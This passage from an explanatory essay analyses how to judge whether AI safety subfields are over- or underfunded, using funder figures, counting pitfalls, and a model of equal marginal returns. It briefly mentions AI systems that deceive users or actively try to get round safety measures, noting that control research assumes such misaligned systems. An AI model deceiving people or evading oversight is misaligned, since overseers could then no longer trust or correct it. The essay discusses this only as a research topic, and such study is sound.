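# Funding across AI safety subfields: how to judge whether spending is too high, too low or about right

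## What it means to say a subfield gets too much or too little

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and campaigning that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines an AI system as safe when it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Donors and researchers often use the term more narrowly. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders with figures up to 2024, counts only research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks (human extinction or a comparable permanent loss), and leaves out fairness, privacy and effects on jobs. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the technical side of the field every year, counts only technical work against large unintended effects, which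 excludes policy, misuse and security. Two people who disagree about whether AI safety has enough money may therefore be counting different things.

### The subfields

A subfield is a line of work within AI safety with its own methods and people. Several are technical. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of a model to find out why it produced a particular output. Evaluators test what a model can do, how it fails and what effects it may have, before or after its release. Researchers in training and oversight study how to teach a model the objectives people intend and how to keep it acting as intended on tasks that people cannot practically check themselves, two problems that *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists side by side. Alignment theorists use mathematics and argument to work out what it would take for an AI system to act as people intend,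 for instance how an assistant should learn a person's preferences when it sees only part of the situation. Researchers in robustness and security try to make systems behave safely in unusual conditions and under deliberate attack, and to protect models from theft and tampering.

The remaining subfields deal with people and institutions. Governance researchers study the rules that could make AI development safer. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on the subject invites projects in technical governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis. Advocates try to get such rules adopted by briefing legislators and regulators, drafting clauses for bills and running public campaigns. Field-builders recruit and train people for all the other subfields, and Coefficient Giving's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* fund such work.

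The borders between subfields are partly a matter of convention. A team that reads a model's internal activity to catch it deceiving its users is doing interpretability, but the project could just as easily be classed as oversight or evaluations. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one. For example, "combating malaria" beats "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. Similarly, "detecting deception from a model's internal activity" might look underfunded while "interpretability" looks well funded, and both judgements could be correct. People can therefore make a subfield look more underfunded by redrawing its borders.

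### Who pays, and why

Foundations, individual donors, AI companies and governments all pay for AI safety, and they want different things from it.

The largest foundation in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose numbers are often best guesses from public information, estimates Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding at $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. A foundation can try to reduce risk for its own sake because it doesn't have to sell a product or win an election, but it still works from a theory about where the danger lies. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems. Schmidt Sciences favours academic research, and its wider AI programme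 also supports work that speeds up the development of AI capabilities.

Individual donors range from people who give small sums through a shared fund to Jaan Tallinn, whose fortune supplies the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the bulletin, Tallinn's priorities include legal limits on AI, such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches. Many foundations also spend the money of one person or one couple, so a subfield that fails to interest three or four people may get too little money regardless of its merits.

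AI companies mostly pay for safety by employing their own researchers. They would need some of this work anyway, because a model that ignores instructions or insults customers is hard to sell. One example is "iterative alignment", in which developers adjust a model after its initial training until its outputs are acceptable. Arb Research loosely estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do this across the industry. Companies also want to avoid scandal and lawsuits, and many of their researchers are worried about catastrophe, but commercial usefulness draws money towards some subjects and away from others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate research concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, with much less on what happens to users and society after release.

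In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed the safety publications of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and analysed the companies' incentives. IAPS's summary of the study names three approaches that may progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics step in: "model organisms" of misalignment (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, so as to study the fault), the safety of many AI systems interacting, and systems built to be safe from the outset. Publications are an imperfect guide to spending because companies don't publish all their safety work, and the review is two years old. Even so, a company can spend as much on a subject as its own interests warrant and still spend less than everyone else would want.

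Governments fund AI safety through science agencies and through state bodies that test AI systems. They want to protect the public, to know enough to regulate, and often to support their own universities and industries. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. In the United States, the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, set aside $20 million for AI safety over 2023 and 2024, though $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. Such mixed arrangements are common. The OpenAI Foundation is even harder to classify because it is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of the company's founders runs the foundation's work on AI resilience.

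These motives help explain why some subfields depend so heavily on philanthropy. Companies have little reason to fund campaigns for rules they would find costly, and governments have little reason to pay people to lobby them, so this advocacy has few funders besides philanthropists. By contrast, the AI industry funds work on making models follow instructions.

### Two kinds of verdict

Suppose, with invented figures, that all funders together spend $100 million a year on AI safety, including $40 million on interpretability. If the best split of that $100 million would give interpretability only $20 million, because the other $20 million would prevent more harm if it went to governance research, then interpretability gets too much. This verdict is relative because it compares interpretability with other subfields that draw on the same fixed budget.

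If the benefits of AI safety work would justify spending $500 million a year, the whole budget is far too small. If a fifth is still the right share for interpretability, it should get $100 million, so its current $40 million is too little. This is an absolute verdict, which compares a subfield's funding with what its benefits are worth. Both verdicts are correct, so a critic who says that interpretability gets too large a share of the money and a defender who says that it needs more than twice as much could agree on every number in the example.

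What a funder should do depends on whether the budget can grow. If it is stuck at $100 million, correcting the imbalance means taking $20 million from interpretability. If it rises to $500 million, interpretability's share should halve, but its funding should more than double. When planned giving is rising steeply, as in 2026, a relative verdict of "too much" is often a reason to direct new money elsewhere, but a weak reason to cut existing funding.

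If you ask a group of experts whether advocacy should receive more resources, some will assume a fixed budget, where more for advocacy means less for another subfield. Others will assume a growing budget and answer "more" for nearly every subfield. The two groups are answering different questions, so their answers are less comparable than they look.

A fund that has committed a set sum to AI safety only has to decide how to divide it among subfields. Coefficient Giving treats AI safety as one of about a dozen causes, so it must also decide how much to give AI safety compared with, say, global health or farm animal welfare. That decision is harder because no common unit measures both a lower chance of catastrophe and a healthier child. 80,000 Hours converts its scores for problems into estimates of impact, and one of its benchmark scores corresponds to an extra worker cutting existential risk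 by 0.00001%. But it advises against relying on such estimates and prefers to use the scores to compare problems.

There is a good reason for the preference. If a funder overestimates the chance of an AI catastrophe tenfold, every subfield that addresses that catastrophe looks ten times too valuable, and their order stays the same. The error does real damage only when the funder compares AI safety with something else. (The protection is incomplete, because subfields address different dangers, and a funder may misjudge one danger more badly than another.)

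### Three questions that people confuse

People arguing about funding often move from "this subfield is important" to "this subfield is short of money" to "more money would help", but these are separate claims. The usual way to separate them is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 for what later became Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In 80,000 Hours' plain version, importance (or scale) is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem, neglectedness concerns how many people and dollars already go towards it, and tractability (or solvability) is how much of the problem would disappear if the direct effort doubled.

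A subfield can be important without being short of money. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), written by an individual donor, lists the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute under the heading "Good but not funding-constrained". The same can be true of a whole subfield if its best groups already have the money for everything they plan to do.

A subfield can also be short of money and still be unable to do much with more. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. It says almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, yet only a tiny number of institutes work on preventing the causes. Many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve, which is one reason it attracts so little money, though 80,000 Hours adds that the size of the problem could still outweigh the difficulty. Parts of alignment theory may be in a similar position, because few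 people can do the work and there is no agreed sign of progress.

Money can also help where the problem is trivial. Suppose a small group wants to fix clumsy wording in chatbots' refusal messages. It has no budget, and $50,000 would let it finish the job, but funding it would be a poor use of a safety budget.

The confusion about shortage is the most persistent, I suspect because low spending is the easiest of the facts to observe.

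 the low figure alone settles little: a subfield may receive almost nothing because nobody in it is ready to spend more. As 80,000 Hours notes, neglect is a good sign only when others have neglected the problem for bad reasons.

*Expert Survey* (2025) shows one way to separate the questions. Respondents rated the importance and tractability of research areas in AI reliability and security separately, and the survey multiplied the two ratings into a score for "promise". Both ratings were tied to how far an additional $10 million would reduce severe harms. The paper acknowledges that its focus on results within two years would disadvantage slower research. The ranking is therefore evidence about where an additional $10 million would do good within two years, but it does not show how much funding each area already has.

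### What a verdict requires

Defending the claim that a subfield gets too much or too little funding requires a figure for current spending, an estimate of marginal return, an alternative use of the money, and a view of the risk.

The figure for current spending has to include everyone who funds the work. A total based only on foundation grants will make training methods look underfunded, because it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own staff. Even an accurate figure doesn't settle whether a subfield should get more. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay on the EA Forum, recommends policy advocacy and work on verifying treaties, and adds that funders neglect advocacy much more than technical safety. If that is right, it shows that advocacy gets too little attention from funders relative to technical safety, but the case for giving it more money still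 needs other support.

Marginal return is the good that the next dollar would do, while average return is the good done per dollar so far. Suppose that the first $10 million spent on evaluations paid for the tests that every developer now uses, and that the next $10 million would pay for slight variations on them. The average return would be excellent, but the marginal return would be low. 80,000 Hours expects this pattern to be normal because people tend to take the best opportunities first, though it allows that returns may rise at very small scales. A subfield's past successes are therefore weak evidence that it needs more money, and a disappointing record does not prove that its next project will fail.

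Almost any competent safety project does some good, so judging whether a subfield gets too much or too little requires asking whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. In theory, a budget is well divided when the last dollar in each subfield does equal good. The alternative is another subfield if the verdict is relative, but it may be another cause, or saving the money for a later year, if the verdict is absolute. The comparison should also account for what others plan to fund. The essay on equilibrium argues that funding work close to what AI companies already have an incentive to do may often have little impact, because the companies would have done it anyway. This argument is strongest when a company needs the result for its product, and weaker when the company would do the work late or keep the findings private, since a donor could then still pay for earlier or more open research.

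Finally, judging whether a subfield gets too much or too little requires a view of which harms are likely, how they would come about and how soon. Arb Research sets out the assumptions behind each technical agenda, and some of them conflict. The case for iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that AI progress is fairly smooth and that a model would find it hard to deceive its developers without practice. Research on AI control, which designs ways to get useful work out of untrustworthy systems, starts by supposing that early powerful systems are misaligned and actively trying to get round safety measures. A funder who finds the first set of assumptions convincing will see less value in giving another dollar to control research than one who fears the second is true.

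Whether a subfield gets too much or too little money depends as much on when its work will be needed as on how that work would reduce risk. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* argues that much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution) is more than 15 years away, and that funders undervalue non-technical work suited to an earlier arrival. On that view, a theory programme that needs 20 years to mature could be getting too much money today, though the same budget could be too small if transformative AI arrives in 2060.

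## How much each subfield receives

No single body tracks AI safety funding, so anyone who wants to know how much a subfield receives has to calculate it. That means choosing a definition of AI safety, collecting the grants that fit it, assigning each grant to a subfield, spreading multi-year grants over the years they cover, removing double-counted money, and estimating unpublished amounts. A different choice at any of these steps can change the conclusion from too little spending to too much.

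### Counts of the whole field

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates spending by organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. They spent an estimated $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and were forecast to spend $10.5 million in 2017. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* quotes about $9 million for 2017, so the forecast has probably changed since publication. In 2014 two institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did nearly all the work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes.

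The overview, last updated in January 2025, draws on the main funders' grant databases. It reports that in 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, $4.3 million. It adds rough estimates of $32 million for the safety teams of four AI companies and $11 million for universities. These figures are now out of date. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports that the foundation committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone. The overview put the foundation's total AI safety grants since 2017 at $336 million, though it used a narrower definition.

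Manifund, an online platform where donors fund projects in public, maintains two current counts of AI safety funding. One is Trace, a searchable database. When it launched in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*, it tracked $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants and 700 funders, going back to 2003. By 1 November it had reached $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. Some of the increase is new giving and some is presumably older giving that Manifund had only just found, but the total doesn't separate them. A sum over two decades is also little help in judging a subfield's present funding, because it doesn't show whether the money was given recently or years ago.

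The other count is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists giving by year. The edition of 1 November 2026 has these figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Statement by a member of staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; at least $130M of grants in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring materials, since removed |
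| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Plan in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations, main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
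| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Grants to 1 November, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10M | €50M promised over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Grants to 1 November, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Money its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, had left on closing, mostly for existing applicants |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, before any correction for overlaps. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Neither total includes any donations that may follow the expected stock market listings of AI companies.

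Most of the 2026 column consists of plans and forecasts, which have been unreliable so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million but recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that opened in July, first expected to move $15 million to $25 million. The target for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, could be too high or too low. Doubling the rise in Longview's published total over the first half of the year gives about $350 million, far above the target in the table.

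The bulletin also leaves out most government money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which compares funding with publications, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes opened in several countries, and that investors put about $268 million into safety start-ups. If governments were still ahead in 2025, the $566 million was less than half of what governments and philanthropists spent together. A count of foundation grants will understate funding for evaluations most, because testing AI systems is a central task of the national institutes.

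Some support is given in kind. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. The bulletin mentions the promise but omits it from the table. At list price it would add $50 million a year, more than most of the funders in the table give, but researchers can't use it to pay salaries.

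### From funders to subfields

Most funders support several subfields, and some support other causes too. The bulletin counts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole $35 million for 2025 as AI safety funding. Sorting that year's recommendations by cause gives about $29.4 million for AI, $2.6 million for biosecurity, $0.2 million for other catastrophic risks and $2.1 million for everything else, including fertility and forecasting. The table's figure is therefore about $5 million too high.

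That breakdown comes from a quick reading of 89 organisations' websites, with each organisation assigned one or two causes. The lower figure for AI, $28.2 million, includes only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI. The upper figure, $30.6 million, includes all funding for organisations with AI as either cause, and $29.4 million is the midpoint. The range is narrow because few of the organisations split their time between AI and another cause.

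Many organisations divide their time between subfields of AI safety, however, so the same method would give much wider ranges there. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that five principal supporters and others had committed that sum during 2025 to expand its technical research and field-building. Nobody outside the organisation can say how much went to each. As an invented example, if specialist groups in a subfield receive $5 million and groups that also do other work receive $15 million, the subfield gets between $5 million and $20 million. Critics and defenders of its funding level can then each choose a figure that supports their case.

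Trace can break funding down by cause, but Manifund warns that AI software assigned most of the cause labels and that some may be wrong. Trace's totals also include guesses for funders that don't report their grants. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes quick grants to fill urgent gaps, Trace gives a total of $47 million but itemises only 9% of it. The other 91% can't be assigned to any subfield, so Trace understates the funding of every subfield the fund supports. Trace also estimates the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, whereas the bulletin, from the same organisation, gives a forecast of $40 million.

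The available figures for single subfields are partial. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million in technical grants for 2024 in Open Philanthropy's database. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of that, or about $19 million, and interpretability, robustness, forecasting and several other lines of work shared the rest. But the database was incomplete. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put the foundation's technical giving for 2024 at $46 million. The share that went to evaluations could be as low as 41%, if they received none of the missing $18 million, or as high as about 80%, if they received all of it. Evaluations may therefore have received most of the money, but these figures don't prove it.

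*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports roughly $1 million in grants for interpretability, but in November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $2.6 million to a single group, EleutherAI, for interpretability research. The $1 million figure must therefore use a narrow definition of interpretability, cover a short period or omit some grants. A claim that interpretability receives too little grant money needs better evidence than this figure.

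The best recent figures by subfield are Coefficient Giving's own, but they are coarse. Its technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Its combined giving to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million to $351 million over the same period. If Coefficient Giving defined technical safety the same way in both sets of figures, security and field-building received $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025, and technical safety's share of the combined total rose from 27% to 45%.

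Coefficient's 2024 total is therefore more than three times as large if security and field-building count as AI safety. Governance research and advocacy aren't listed by name in either set of figures. They may be partly counted under field-building or left out of the total altogether, so a critic who thinks they get too little has no firm figure for what the field's largest funder spends on them.

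### Dates and double counting

Researchers can take years to spend a grant. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to count money in the year researchers spent it. For the Future of Life Institute's first grants, awarded in 2015, the Centre assumed that researchers spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later, partly because universities take months to release funds.

Most later counts use the date of the award, which is easier to find. In 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended a three-year grant of $68 million for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Counting the grant by award date adds $68 million to 2026 and nothing to the next two years, while spreading it evenly adds about $23 million to each of the three years. Someone who compared 2026 with 2027 by award date could conclude that Coefficient had stopped funding this kind of work, even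 though Epoch AI was still spending the grant as planned.

According to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024, excluding those for evaluations, were about 80% below their 2022 peak. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* warns that the foundation's annual totals swing because it often makes large multi-year grants, such as one of $11 million over five years to a centre at Berkeley in 2021. New awards probably did fall, but research activity would have fallen less, because groups that received multi-year grants before 2024 would still have had money to spend that year.

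Money also passes through several organizations before reaching a researcher. In 2025 the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund, whose donations for the year came to about $5.9 million. Adding the two rows of the table therefore counts almost a third of Manifund's total twice. The overview avoids one such double count by excluding the grants that Open Philanthropy made to the Long-Term Future Fund, which were about half of that fund's money.

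BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, is harder to count because it both receives and makes grants. Coefficient Giving awarded it $25.6 million in 2025 for three years, and by November 2026 BlueDot had since made about $9 million in grants to people in AI safety and biosecurity. Some of the same dollars may therefore be counted twice, in 2025 as Coefficient's money and in 2026 as BlueDot's.

According to the bulletin, such overlaps shouldn't change the overall picture much. That is probably right for the total, which one foundation dominates, but less so for field-building. Training organisations and small regrantors pass money on as part of their work, and counting a few million dollars twice could noticeably inflate the total for a subfield of that size.

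### Checking Coefficient Giving's totals

Coefficient is so large that errors in its figures matter more than errors in all the other funders' figures. The bulletin reaches $409 million for 2025 by adding two of the foundation's public grant lists: 189 grants worth $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, and 43 grants worth $85.0 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund.

GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, so some of the $85.0 million presumably went to causes other than AI and should not count toward the $409 million. That total also leaves out some grants, because the public lists are incomplete. Coefficient's own figure for its AI giving, $351 million, is larger than the first list, so at least $27 million of that giving is either in the second list or missing from both. Anything from $350 million to a little over $400 million is defensible for 2025, depending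 on how much of the second list is AI work and whether governance is counted.

The lists also change after publication. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the GCR Opportunities total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified grants. That $12.0 million drop is larger than the $10 million Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety in the whole year.

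The $1 billion figure for 2026 is for AI alone. The bulletin describes it too broadly, as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics. Its source is *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026). Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, expected about $1 billion "in AI grantmaking" from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, not counting money from other donors. In September, Coefficient confirmed that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building. It listed its biosecurity grants separately, at more than $150 million so far.

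The reported figures for Coefficient Giving still don't add up if AI alone receives more than $1 billion. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the foundation is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes. According to The Next Web, roughly half of that is a $1 billion allocation to global health charities, which leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and everything else.

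The likeliest explanation is that the figures measure different things. A three-year grant counts in full when the foundation commits it, but only part of the money leaves the bank in the first year. If so, AI safety organisations will receive well under $1 billion from Coefficient in 2026, even if the commitments exceed it. (The OpenAI Foundation shows how wide the gap can be: by late September it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.)

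Relying on the public lists would produce a very different answer for 2026. By the autumn they showed only $240.6 million and $46.3 million, a total of $287 million. The missing grants included $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control; and $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety.

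These three total at least $240 million, all for technical work or for recruiting technical researchers. The grant to Resolution alone is larger than Coefficient's entire technical safety giving in 2025. A subfield breakdown based on the public lists in October 2026 would therefore have badly understated technical research. It could have wrongly suggested that foundations were neglecting alignment, because it would have left out the largest AI safety grant Coefficient had ever made.

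### Spending inside AI companies

The largest gap in every count is AI companies' spending on their own safety staff. No published budgets were available for any of the counts, so the estimates multiply the number of staff by the cost per person. The Centre for Effective Altruism asked researchers how much of their time went to AI safety and assumed $300,000 a year for each full-time researcher, including overheads and computing.

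*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the safety teams at four AI companies cost a total of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It guesses that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have 5 to 20 people working on safety, Anthropic has 10 to 40, and Conjecture, a smaller company, has 5 to 15. It multiplies each team's size by a typical salary at that company, then roughly doubles the result to cover other expenses. The doubling is based on the tax returns of two nonprofits, MIRI and Redwood Research, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. The estimate is probably too low, because AI companies spend far more on computing than nonprofits do and the team sizes are several years old.

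The answer depends even more on who counts as safety staff. Arb Research loosely estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment. At $600,000 per person, the figure the overview uses for OpenAI and Anthropic, that comes to about $300 million a year, more than half of everything in the bulletin's column for 2025. But much of this work also improves the product. If only a tenth of it counts as safety, the total drops to $30 million. A funder who counts all of it will probably conclude that training methods need no philanthropy, while one who counts a tenth could conclude that they do.

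Even an accurate dollar total can be a misleading measure of how much work is being done, because companies pay much more than nonprofits. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's model, a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much, though the Centre noted that the researcher would not necessarily do ten times as much good. Several key researchers had made such a move by 2016. That year, total spending doubled while spending on AI strategy (research on policy and the long-run course of AI) grew by about 20%, and the Centre warned that non-technical work was falling behind. Higher pay for the same technical researchers probably explains part of that gap.

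The pay problem is a good reason to count people instead of dollars, but headcounts vary with the definition of who belongs to the field. Around 2020, 94 people had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and about 37 of them worked on the subject full time. A review of the research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. A mailing list for people interested in the field had 400 members, most of them junior, and a database of people in AI safety held 778 names, including many who were inactive or worked on other risks. The largest of these numbers is 21 times the smallest. A headcount also gives a student the same weight as the leader of a research programme.

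Counting papers at least shows what people work on, and it can reveal work that grants don't pay for. Delaney, Guest and Williams used this method to look for gaps in AI companies' safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its grants, while funding for governance outpaced its publications.

Part of the first mismatch may come from the doubtful $1 million figure. The rest makes sense if companies and universities pay for most interpretability research from their own budgets, because a count of grants would then make the subfield look far more neglected than it is. Much governance work ends in a briefing or a draft clause and never becomes a paper, so the second mismatch doesn't show that funders overpay for it. Security work probably goes unpublished too, since companies have good reason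 not to reveal how they protect their models.

### Work in universities

Universities publish nearly all their research but label little of it "AI safety". *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that academics normally contribute about $1 million a year beyond what funders in the effective altruism movement already pay for. The National Science Foundation's programme raised that figure to $11 million in 2023. The overview's estimates range from $220,000, if only academics connected to the movement are counted, to $64 million. It also cites a much higher estimate, in which academia contributes roughly as much to AI safety as the movement does.

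The case for the higher estimate starts from the size of academia. Between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. Some of them study short-term safety, such as how to make today's systems cope with unusual inputs, and some research on capabilities helps with short-term safety as a by-product. Part of all this should carry over to more advanced systems. The relevant share of academic AI work is then

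$R = (c \times o \times l) + (s \times l)$

where $c$ is the share of the work that goes to capabilities, $o$ the share of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, $s$ the share that goes to short-term safety directly, and $l$ the share of short-term safety work that also helps with advanced AI.

With invented values of 80% for $c$, 10% for $o$, 5% for $s$ and 20% for $l$, $R$ is 2.6%, or about 2,300 of 90,000 people. Their work is discounted by 80% because they aren't trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. That leaves the equivalent of about 470 dedicated researchers, more than most of the headcounts from around 2020. On this view, AI safety was never as neglected as its small budgets suggested, though it was tiny compared with capabilities research.

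Critics of the argument mostly accept its structure but reject the discount. They think the hardest alignment problems need sustained attention, and that people trying to do something else rarely solve them by accident. One critic guessed that dedicated researchers do about 70% of the useful work. If there are 300 of them in the example above, the 2,300 academics produce only as much as 130 dedicated researchers, a discount of about 94%. Another thought that working on a relevant topic without the risk in mind might remove anywhere from 10% to 98% of the work's value. At 98%, the academics are equivalent to fewer than 50 dedicated researchers.

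Defenders reply that the estimate leaves out strengths of universities, including senior researchers who can train others, influence on policy and access to government money. Neither side has measured the value of the research, so the dispute rests on impressions of whose work has mattered. The critics have the better case on alignment theory, where few academics outside the field study the same questions.

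The discount for academic work need not be the same for every subfield. Anyone who uses a model needs it to be robust. A hospital that reads scans with AI, for example, needs to know when an image differs from those the model learned from. Companies and academics therefore study robustness for their own reasons, and some of their results should transfer to AI safety. Explaining a model's outputs is also a popular academic subject, but one researcher who deploys medical AI judged that over 90% of that work revealed little about how models work inside. A single discount for all academic work would therefore make robustness look more neglected than it is and hide how few people study the inner mechanisms of models.

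## Comparing subfields by the value of the next dollar

Even a complete count of spending wouldn't show whether the money is going to the right subfields. Economists have a simple rule for comparing what the next dollar would do in each one, but it is hard to apply, mainly because the numbers it needs are hard to find.

### Equal marginal returns

Suppose funders have a budget $B$ to divide among several subfields, and an amount $x_i$ given to subfield $i$ produces a return $R_i(x_i)$, such as a reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. They want the largest possible total:

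$\max \sum_i R_i(x_i)$ subject to $\sum_i x_i = B$

Moving a dollar from subfield $j$ to subfield $i$ gains the marginal return in $i$, written $R_i'(x_i)$, and loses the marginal return in $j$. If the two returns differ, moving money to the subfield with the higher one raises the total. So at the best split, every funded subfield has the same marginal return. A subfield whose first dollar would do less good than that should receive nothing. The argument assumes diminishing returns, because otherwise moving money might not narrow the gap between the two returns.

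To turn the rule into amounts, someone has to say how fast returns diminish. A common assumption is that they are logarithmic, so that $R_i(x_i) = a_i \ln(x_i)$, where the weight $a_i$ is larger for a more valuable subfield. Every doubling of a subfield's money then brings the same gain. Its marginal return is $a_i / x_i$, which can only be equal across subfields if money is proportional to weight:

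$x_i = B \times \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$

Here is an invented example with a total budget of $100 million.

| Subfield | Weight | Current spending | Return on the next $1 million | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 5 | $60M | 0.08 | $50M |
| Governance research | 3 | $10M | 0.30 | $30M |
| Robustness | 2 | $30M | 0.07 | $20M |

The weights add up to 10, so evaluations should get five tenths of the budget, governance research three tenths and robustness two tenths. Evaluations and robustness each get $10 million too much, and governance research gets $20 million too little. Correcting this would do as much good as adding $17 million to the budget and keeping the old proportions.

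Now suppose the funders underestimated evaluations, which should have a weight of 8. The weights then add up to 13, and the best split becomes about $62 million, $23 million and $15 million. Evaluations still receive $60 million, but that amount is now about right instead of too high. The verdicts on the other two subfields don't change.

Some verdicts are more sensitive than others to errors in the weights. If the other two subfields keep their original weights, $60 million is exactly right for evaluations if they have a weight of 7.5 instead of 5. By the same test, $10 million is right for governance research only if it has a weight of about 0.8 instead of 3. Estimates of these weights could easily be wrong by half, so the verdict on evaluations is fragile, while the verdict on governance research is fairly safe.

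The same calculation can be run in reverse to find the weights that would justify the current split. Those weights are 6, 1 and 3, so anyone who defends the split must believe that a dollar would do six times as much good in evaluations as in governance research if both had the same funding. People may find it easier to debate that claim than whether $60 million is a lot.

The best split applies to all funders' money combined, so a single donor needn't copy it. A newcomer with $5 million should give all of it to governance research, where the next dollar does more than three times as much good as in evaluations. Governance research would remain the better choice until its funding reached about $36 million. This assumes that other funders don't react. If a large foundation had planned to fill the same gap and now spends its money elsewhere, the newcomer has in effect funded whatever the foundation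 chose instead.

Funders can apply the rule without drawing any curves. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy did this in global health. Staff converted benefits into a common unit, the good done by giving $1 to someone with an income of $50,000. A year of healthy life counted as 100,000 units, and doubling one person's income for a year counted as about 35,000. Staff then set a bar for grants. In 2021 it was 1,000 units per dollar, or a healthy year for every $100. They funded grants above the bar, saved the money otherwise, and lowered the bar if they consistently found too few good grants. Using the same bar for every cause pushes marginal returns towards equality, because each cause gets funded until its next grant would fall below the bar.

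Oehlsen's account excludes global catastrophic risks, the part of the foundation's giving that covers AI. The obvious unit for comparing those grants is the change in the chance of catastrophe, but nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen, and it is even harder to attribute a reduction in risk to one grant. A common bar for AI safety would therefore depend on judgement far more than the bar for malaria does.

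### What goes into a marginal return

The weights in the example combine everything that matters about a subfield except its current funding. The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework splits them up. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, gave the framework a precise form in a 2016 talk published on the EA Forum. If $U$ is the good done, $s$ the share of the problem solved and $x$ the resources spent, then

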